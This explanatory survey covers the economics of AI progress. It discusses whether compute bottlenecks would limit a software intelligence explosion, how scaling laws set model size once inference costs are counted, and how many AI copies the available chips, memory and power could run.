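Epoch AI argued in a blog post that experiments and insight are probably complements, because inputs in other parts of the economy often are. It said it knew of no good estimate for AI research, and used as an example Oberfield and Raval's finding that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. This elasticity, σ, is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of their inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that with complements this strong, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. With equal weights on the two inputs, the pace of research can rise to just under 6 times its starting level.

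Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes this argument and objects to it on several grounds, including that a ρ measured in factories may not apply to AI research. Such estimates are hard to get right even for factories. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while a software explosion would raise labour by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median guess was a factor of six. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if the median is right, better researchers alone would speed up progress by slightly more than the ceiling for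 ρ = −0.4.

Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms cannot make good use of many new workers at first, but later find methods that suit them. Forethought thinks fast AI systems could make this adjustment in days or weeks. That seems too quick, because thinking faster does not shorten experiments. An economy with decades to adjust can also replace its machines, but the AI systems would have to use the chips they have.

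A stronger objection is that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments, those close to the size of the largest training runs, count, and that their number stays the same because the largest runs also get better. Forethought replies that researchers may be able to learn what they need from much smaller experiments. It adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips for ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

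Some evidence suggests that small experiments can't fully replace large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the main phase of training 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. The paper also suggests that this gap may exist because developers were expanding their compute and so looked for algorithms that suited large runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms and find them.

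Forethought also estimates ρ from how high the ceiling could plausibly be. It considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because unlimited labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, and optimise every piece of software. It concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. But the ceiling also depends on α, which Forethought assumed to be 0.5. When both inputs start at 1, α is the share of research spending that goes on compute, provided companies divide their spending efficiently. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI put that share at about two thirds in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). With that weight, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 is 7.6 instead of 32, and a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12. Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic can also accept a low ceiling.

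The last objection is to the formula itself, which assumes that the scarcer input limits overall progress. AI research could advance by several routes, such as small experiments, better data, or better tools around an existing model, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Forethought's final, very tentative estimate is a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software alone could increase effective compute for training by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year.

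### Why a ρ of zero may not be enough

Forethought thinks that without a hard ceiling, at ρ = 0, the returns to software research are more than high enough for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's estimates suggest the returns are too low. Ho and Whitfill measure the returns by a number r, which is 1 if doubling the research input doubles software efficiency and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. If research needed only labour, any r above 1 would produce an explosion, because each gain in efficiency would add more than enough AI researchers to find the next one.

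An explosion requires a higher r if research needs compute as well as labour. With a compute share of two thirds and ρ = 0, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by 2^(1/3), or 1.26, so r must be above 3. Their method gives an r of about 0.96 from OpenAI's growth in staff, compute and efficiency. Their estimates from counts of published papers are higher, but all the central estimates are below 3.

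These numbers are also uncertain, because the company data leave out the academic research that companies such as OpenAI draw on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r. But even without a ceiling, the outcome also depends on compute's share of research, as the disagreement with Forethought at ρ = 0 shows.

### Estimates from four AI companies

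Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. A company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. They therefore estimated σ from

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

If the elasticity is above 1, ρ is positive and there is no ceiling. Below 1, ρ is negative, and an explosion on fixed chips would require ideas to become so much easier to find that human researchers alone could cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

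Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from a business database, wages from financial statements and job listings, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year.

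With research compute as the input, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that compute and labour can easily replace each other. An alternative version uses the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, so each experiment takes more compute as those models grow. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and at 0 extra labour adds nothing without more experiments.

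The answers differ because they depend on how the price of compute is measured. Over the period, wages' share of spending fell and compute's share rose. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, so by that measure companies shifted their spending toward the cheaper input, as they would if compute could replace labor. But models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Measured that way, compute took a growing share of spending even as its price rose, as it would if companies could not do without it.

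Both estimates are uncertain. The low one assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption the number of full-size experiments never changes, so the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong if the ratio has varied. The real ratio is also unclear. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The high estimate depends on how the price of compute is calculated, and an alternative calculation gives 0.89 (a ρ of −0.12). Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this value is below 1 instead of above it, although the data can't distinguish it from 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive.

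### Whether the loop now sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is strong enough at present, which they can do without knowing ρ. More capable AI speeds up research, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make AI more capable. With chips and staff held constant, the loop sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

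They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the gain would have been roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research effort rises by less than staff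 productivity because research also needs compute. But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that include one of tenfold a year for all stages of training combined. If that estimate is right and the other inputs stay the same, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The 9% would then be above the threshold, so the loop would already be strong enough.

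A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it, because AI may be good at improving only some parts of the software. If two necessary processes each use half of a model's compute and AI can improve only one of them, even cutting that one's compute to zero would just halve the total. Progress would therefore be fast at first and then stall. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found something similar when it set AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to spending on human labour held up much better. METR's curve for the agents comes from a single run.

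*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives a more favourable estimate. In its model, AI's contribution to research depends on the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, because if AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if it only learns new tasks, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more work. With a fixed number of chips, the AI workforce in this model grows when running an AI of a given ability takes less compute.

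Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns that must exceed 1. His main estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). He drew values for all the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest improvement and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

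His calculation counts the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments, so it does not test Epoch AI's objection. Adding the experiment bottleneck could only make an explosion less likely.

Even if chips were abundant, the difficulty of dividing up research would also limit progress. The standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try out one change before they can plan the next. AI researchers would have an advantage over people, since new copies would start with everything the others know. But if their number grew faster than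 their ability to divide up the work, an explosion in technological progress would be slower. If that ability improved only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, there might be no explosion at all.

### The value of ρ outside the observed range

These calculations help identify which assumptions matter. With equal weights, raising ρ from −0.5 to −0.2 raises the ceiling eightfold, and raising it to 0 removes the ceiling. The calculations cannot establish what ρ would be for a workforce thousands of times larger than any that has existed. With ten times today's labour, the pace is 3.2 if ρ is 0 and 2.8 if ρ is −0.2. Data as rough as Whitfill and Wu's could hardly distinguish the two, even though with unlimited labour a ρ of −0.2 limits the pace to 32 and a ρ of 0 sets no limit. ρ might also change as labour grows, but the formula holds it constant to keep the mathematics simple.

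Experiments could narrow the range. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They also want to test how well algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones, although a full-scale test would need as much compute as training a frontier model. Trammell suggests having larger and larger groups of AI agents work on one well-defined problem for a fixed time. These groups could be far larger than any human research staff, but a result on one small problem might not carry over to the design of a frontier model.

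## Scaling-law calculations of the best model size

A developer has to choose a model's size before training it, and that choice largely determines what the model will cost to run. Developers use scaling laws to make it. These are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predict a model's quality from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

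where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the runs.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the penalty for the model's limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. Both shrink slowly. With α at about 0.35, halving the size penalty takes about seven times as many parameters.

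### From larger models to more data

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the most efficient use of a fixed amount of compute was to train a very large model on relatively little data and stop well before it had learned all it could. They calculated that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Companies then built models of up to 530 billion parameters and trained most of them on roughly 300 billion tokens.

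Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They tested this against DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests, and it needs a quarter as much arithmetic per token to run.

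Hoffmann and colleagues trace their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters and which developers lower as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it on the same schedule in every run, so a model that stopped early looked worse than it would have on a schedule that matched its training length. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, many with under 100 million parameters. Erdil says the switch to the Chinchilla recipe is one reason frontier models shrank after GPT-4, and notes that the switch can only happen once.

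The recipe is usually summarised as 20 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this ratio in three ways. Two agreed with that figure, but the third, fitting the formula above, implied about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart, refitted the formula and got about 20. The original fitting software had stopped too early, as a lead author on the Chinchilla paper confirmed, and rounding in the published constants made the fit worse.

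| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 |
| Refitted | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, of which 0.081 is the size penalty and 0.075 is the data penalty. The rest is E, which is the same for every model, so all the differences in loss between models come from these two small penalties.

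### Adding the cost of use

A ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. It ignores what happens afterwards. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss instead and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its whole life. If T is the number of tokens the model will process for its users, the amount to minimise is

6ND + 2NT

If T is zero, making the model 1% larger costs as much as training it on 1% more data. Once people use the model, 1% more parameters adds 1% to the whole bill, while 1% more data adds 1% only to the training part. Parameters have therefore become more expensive relative to data by a factor of (6ND + 2NT) ÷ 6ND, or 1 + T/(3D). At the best size, the benefit of each has to match its cost, which gives

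α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + T/(3D))

As T grows, the right-hand side grows too, so the best model has a larger size penalty and a smaller data penalty, which means it is smaller and trained for longer. No general formula gives N and D directly, but a computer can find them by trial and error.

With the refitted constants, a 30-billion-parameter model that reaches its loss with the least training compute needs 0.58 trillion training tokens. The table compares this model with the models that reach the same loss with the least total compute for training and use, at different amounts of use.

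| Tokens served | Best size | Training tokens | Extra training compute | Saving in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 billion | 0.58 trillion | – | – |
| 1 trillion | 20 billion | 0.92 trillion | 7% | 8% |
| 10 trillion | 11.6 billion | 2.4 trillion | 65% | 43% |
| 100 trillion | 7.6 billion | 9.5 trillion | 320% | 68% |

Ten trillion tokens is a small amount, since a single rack would generate about 13 trillion in a year at the 400,000 tokens per second that Epoch AI estimated for Kimi K2.6. Over ten trillion tokens, the smaller model takes 0.7 × 10²³ more FLOP to train but 3.7 × 10²³ fewer to run.

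Sardana and colleagues used almost the original constants, which give a starting point of 1.56 trillion training tokens for a 30-billion-parameter model. Training then takes a larger share of total compute, so shrinking the model saves less. For ten trillion tokens served, they found that the best size was 13.6 billion parameters, which reduced total compute by 28% but required 29% more training compute.

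Minimising arithmetic can also understate the case for small models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when generating text. Sardana and colleagues repeated the calculation in dollars, assuming that chips reach 50% of their top speed in training and when reading prompts, but only 1% when generating text. For a model of the same quality serving 5 trillion tokens, minimising dollars instead of arithmetic reduced the best size from 16.4 billion parameters to 8.6 billion. The 8.6-billion-parameter model would cost $4.5 million over its lifetime, compared with $10.8 million for the 30-billion-parameter model given by the Chinchilla recipe. Serving more users at once would raise the 1% figure and increase the best size.

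The formula sets a minimum model size for a given quality, however long the training. With unlimited data, the data penalty disappears, so the size penalty can grow to at most the previous sum of the two. The smallest possible model is then about 15% of the size that takes the least compute to train, whatever the quality, or 4.4 billion parameters in the example. Overtraining alone could therefore cut the arithmetic per token at most about sevenfold. With the original constants, the minimum is nearer 10%.

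Nobody has established that real models have such a minimum. Harm de Vries suggested one at about 30%. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to look for a point where more data stops helping, and found none. The loss of their smallest model (150 million parameters) was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But a loss that keeps falling can still be approaching a floor, so this result does not rule out the minimum in the formula.

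The calculation explains why a developer who expects heavy use would train a small model from the start, even though a larger one would take less compute to train to the same performance. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. The calculation doesn't show whether an existing large model can be shrunk, because its constants describe models trained from scratch on ordinary text. Pruning starts from a trained model, and distillation uses a larger model's outputs instead of ordinary text.

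### Long reasoning and cheaper chips

The calculation so far assumes that the number of tokens served doesn't depend on the model. But many models now write long chains of reasoning before answering, or make several attempts, and a small model may need more of both. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the best size larger or smaller.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, find that it favours even smaller models. They add a term for k, the number of attempts at each question:

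L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L here measures the chance that at least one attempt is right. The number of attempts, k, is the fixed answering budget divided by 2N, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. The fit used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and succeeded on 49.9% of passages with about 27 attempts at each. The best conventionally trained model, which used the same training compute, had 455 million parameters and succeeded on 27.3% with two attempts. Further training on specific tasks weakened the case for overtraining but did not overturn it.

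This is weak evidence for a rule about frontier models. Every model had fewer than a billion parameters, and on the other three established tests even the best overtrained model succeeded less than 2% of the time. Counting a question as solved if any attempt is correct also assumes that someone can identify the correct attempt. The compute estimate of 2N per token leaves out the key-value cache.

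*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the cache and reaches the opposite conclusion. It converts memory traffic into an equivalent number of operations and compares the Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. For a text of 32,000 tokens, the largest model needs 8 GB of cache and the smallest 3.5 GB, a ratio of only 2.3, although the largest has over 50 times as many parameters. When answers are long and many users share the parameters, reading the cache accounts for most of the equivalent operations, so using a small model instead of a large one saves little.

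Sadhukhan and colleagues recommend spending a growing compute budget on a larger model first, up to about 14 billion parameters, and only then on longer reasoning or more attempts. In another family of models, the threshold was 7 billion. Following this rule gave the same accuracy with as little as a third of the resources. The threshold depends on the cache's design, and compressed caches like Kimi K2.6's should lower it. Sadhukhan and colleagues reply that compression only divides cache traffic by a constant, and the total still grows with the square of the answer's length.

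The memory accounting probably explains much of the disagreement, and it is the more realistic of the two for long answers. But Sadhukhan and colleagues compared finished models, so their result doesn't show how long to train a new one. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of this kind of evidence, adds that extra computation per answer can make up for a model's smaller size only if the model already succeeds reasonably often, since repeated attempts don't help with a problem it never solves.

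Erdil gives another reason to expect larger models. He thinks a small model does better on a very limited budget, but a larger one gains more as the budget grows, because the small one may lose track of a long text or miss the patterns that hard problems require. Cheaper chips increase the budget. The formula gives a similar result even without reasoning. If compute becomes ten times cheaper and the developer spends the same money on a better model, the best size rises about threefold if use also grows about threefold, and less if use grows faster. Falling chip prices can therefore make models larger even while overtraining makes them smaller for a given quality.

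### Total and active parameters

The best size for a mixture-of-experts model has to be given as both total parameters and active parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) finds that as a model becomes sparser, meaning that it uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token, it should have more total parameters and fewer active ones. Sparser models also reached a lower loss, and both results held for every training budget in the study. Using fewer parameters per token leaves compute for more training tokens, while the extra experts give the model more room to store what it learns.

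*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) likewise recommends fewer active parameters and more data as the number of experts grows. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) adds terms for sparsity to the Chinchilla formula and finds the same pattern at five budgets. Its fits predicted the loss of larger models, which were not used in the fitting, to within half a percent. Running the best model according to these results takes less arithmetic per token but more memory.

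A low loss does not always mean good reasoning. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained families of models on the same 125 billion tokens and varied the number of experts. As they added experts, loss kept falling and performance on trivia questions kept improving. Performance on school mathematics problems improved only until the models had roughly 6 billion *total* parameters, or about 20 training tokens per parameter, and then got worse. Of two models with equal loss, the one with more active parameters reasoned better. Neither reinforcement learning (training on the model's own attempts at problems) nor more computation per answer removed the effect.

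With a fixed body of text, each added expert also means less data per parameter, so a developer with far more text could presumably add many more experts before performance on mathematics gets worse. But the result weakens the assumption that two models with the same loss are equally good. Sardana and colleagues found that loss closely tracked the average score over many tests. That average could hide a small or sparse model's weakness in one skill. If that skill is reasoning, the cheapest model that reaches a given loss may not be the cheapest one that can do the job.

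### How far to trust the constants

The constants are reported more precisely than they are known. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that links the best model size to training compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own refit estimates the exponents much more precisely than B, which it puts at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. The constants also change with the training text. D counts tokens regardless of quality, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that better data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter.

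Overtraining requires using the formula beyond the range of the data it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost all their models on fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, but the last row of the worked example needs 1,250. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula to their own runs, leaving out the longest runs made it overestimate the benefit of extra data. None of their fits matched the smallest model's longest runs well. The savings in the last row are therefore probably too high, and the best model size too low.

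*Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that, on a large set of training runs, predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error, though it was barely better on the furthest extrapolations. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the choice of formula, training setup and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit the details needed to check their conclusions.

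Much of this matters less for choosing a model's size, because total compute changes slowly near the best size. In the example with ten trillion tokens served, a model of 15 billion parameters would use only 7% more compute over its lifetime than the best one, which has 11.6 billion. Choosing too small a model adds more. At 8 billion parameters the total would be 32% higher, because the training data needed to reach the same loss rises steeply as the model approaches the smallest size that can reach it. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that a range of mixture-of-experts designs comes within 0.1% of the lowest loss. A developer who is unsure of the constants, or of how many people will use the model, can therefore choose a somewhat larger model with little extra compute.

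## Estimates of how many AI systems the chips, memory and power can run

A company that has just finished training a model already has the chips to run many copies of it. Since training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, chips that trained it on D tokens could process 3D tokens in the same time. This number doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs proportionally more chips both to train and to run.

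If training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes 100 days, the same chips could process 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. That is 5.2 million tokens per second, enough for about 150,000 copies each writing 35 tokens per second. Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe calls for 3.2 times as many training tokens when training compute increases tenfold, so if training still takes 100 days, the chips used could run 3.2 times as many copies of the larger model. A developer might be able to run only a handful of copies if each piece of work took an enormous number of tokens, but the model's size alone would not cause this.

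Real services fall well short of 3D because generating text leaves the arithmetic units waiting for memory. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, a forum post, gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, spread over 20 H100 chips. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.05 milliseconds, but fetching the parameters from memory takes 27 milliseconds, so the chips use about 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity. In principle, serving about 500 users at once would use all of it. But the parameters fill the 80 GB of memory on each chip, so the operator would need more chips to hold even one user's cache.

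Training avoids this problem because it processes many tokens in parallel. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes that chips reach 40% of their top speed in training and 10% when serving users. With those figures, 3D becomes 0.75D, and the 150,000 copies become about 37,000. Sardana and colleagues' figures of 50% and 1% would leave about 3,000. Even 3,000 copies would be a large staff, but the count varies fiftyfold depending on how busy the operator can keep the chips.

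### What counts as one copy

Dean wrote his forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In his summary, he forecasts that by the end of that year the leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. He assumes humans think at 10 words per second, so each copy would produce 500 words per second. His quarterly table has lower figures of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, or about 32 times human speed, which makes their total output roughly 40% of the summary's.

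The calculation uses an imagined chip with 17.8 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB per second. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 TB at 4 bits each, and Dean leaves 11 TB for caches, which he says would hold 440 texts of 20,000 tokens. To write one token for every text, the chip has to read all 16 TB, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second. A thousand chips could run 440,000 copies at that speed. If each model were spread over ten chips and served only ten users, each copy would write 1,350 tokens per second, but there would be only 1,000 copies, and total output would fall to about a fifteenth.

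The figure of 440 texts depends on a compact cache. Dean's model has 250 layers. If each layer recorded 50,000 keys and 50,000 values per token at 4 bits per number, a text of 20,000 tokens would take 250 GB, and only 44 texts would fit. His figure therefore implies a cache a tenth of that size. Engineers can already make the cache even smaller, at least for smaller models. Kimi K2.6, the trillion-parameter open model, needs about a thirty-fifth as much cache per token as Dean's figure implies.

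Dean also expects the best model to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. Even so, output per chip rises only 1.5-fold in his table, and most of the growth comes from having more chips. He acknowledges that the 6% share is a guess. He keeps it low because running more AI researchers would take compute from their experiments, which get 35%.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips, could run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models, counting all memory shipped through 2027. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the estimate also uses serving benchmarks and the cost of an agent-hour, and the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models. The choice of model therefore changes the count by more than the gap between the low and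 high frontier estimates. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger.

A rack can hold more agents in memory than can write at once. After loading Kimi K2.6, a rack of 72 GB200 chips has about 12.9 TB left, enough for the caches of 2,900 agents with 128,000 tokens each. By Epoch AI's calibration, real racks achieve perhaps 30% of their advertised bandwidth, which would let only about 800 of those agents write 35 tokens per second at the same time. The rest could be waiting for a program to finish or a web page to load. Operators can also move idle caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives when long conversations fill the fast memory, as in systems described by SemiAnalysis.

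Counts of brain-equivalents are lower than counts of language-model copies because a language model can write at a usable speed with much less arithmetic than Carlsmith estimates for a brain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per brain, those chips could run about 15 million brain-equivalents. Epoch AI once estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", but only around 100,000 by the brain measure.

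| Estimate | Hardware | One copy | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example, with Dean's chip speeds | The chips that trained the model | Writes 35 tokens per second | 37,000 |
| Dean's summary | 6% of one company's compute, end of 2027 | Thinks 50 times as fast as a person | 1 million |
| Brain measure | All AI chips, January 2026 | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 15 million |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Memory shipped through 2027 | An agent on a frontier model | 33 to 171 million |

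None of these estimates is a count of workers. A person types about one token per second but may think in words ten times as fast, so the result changes tenfold depending on which speed is the benchmark. If a system needs 100 times as many tokens as a person to do a job, the number of worker-equivalents falls a hundredfold, and if it cannot do the job, the number is zero. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of the six models tested on tasks done by Epoch's staff met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

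### The calculation of a compute crunch

In May 2026 Epoch AI asked whether demand for tokens would soon exceed what AI chips can produce. It imagined that all the GB200 and GB300 chips NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025 were serving Kimi K2.6. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power and would fill 48,000 racks.

An operator can read one user's prompt while writing for others, so the time for a batch of requests is the longer of the totals for arithmetic and memory traffic. For B users who each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, a GB200 rack would ideally need

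arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory traffic: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Fetching the shared parameters 1,000 times takes 869 milliseconds. Increasing the batch size stops saving money at about 869 users. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, it stops saving money at about 130 users, because attention makes the arithmetic grow faster than the memory traffic.

Epoch AI then fitted the model to benchmark runs. The fit suggested that chips reach 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The last column below shows Epoch AI's totals divided by 35 tokens per second.

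| Prompt length, for 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second, all racks | Copies writing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

This capacity was enough for existing use. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, including prompts. If its prompts were eight times as long as its answers, about 130 million of those were output tokens. The publication Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at about 5 billion tokens per second, also including prompts. The racks could handle that load with short or medium prompts, even if every request went to a trillion-parameter model.

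Heavy use by programmers would be harder to serve. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including roughly a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers reportedly had a budget of $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI estimates that at these rates, the roughly 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the upper figure is eight times what the racks could produce.

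Demand also seemed to be growing faster than supply. Token use was rising about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers, while the capacity to serve a fixed model was rising 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples each year, so a fivefold surplus of capacity would last about 18 months. Epoch AI concluded that there would probably soon be a shortage of capacity for agents that process long texts. It expected the price of frontier models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours.

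The two growth rates are not directly comparable, because supply is measured for one model of fixed size, while the tokens come from many different models. Some of the growth in tokens probably comes from small, cheap models that need little hardware. Epoch AI acknowledges this, and also that prices changed over the period. Part of the tenfold growth in tokens may therefore reflect cheaper models rather than pressure on the chip supply.

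The figure for long prompts is also too low for many agents. Epoch AI assumed that the model rereads the whole 128,000-token prompt for every 1,000 tokens it writes, but an agent that takes many steps on one task can keep its cache and read only what is new. With the calibrated bandwidth and about 800 such agents per rack, the 48,000 racks could run about 38 million agents, nearly three times the 14 million in the table. This rough figure leaves out speculative decoding, which would raise it. Even so, 38 million agents would produce 1.3 billion tokens per second, less than the upper estimate of programmers' demand.

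### Capacity for agents grew faster than arithmetic

Epoch AI later built an index for this kind of work, estimating how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press account of the index, reports that the agent capacity of all the AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Their peak speed on 8-bit numbers grew only 2.6-fold.

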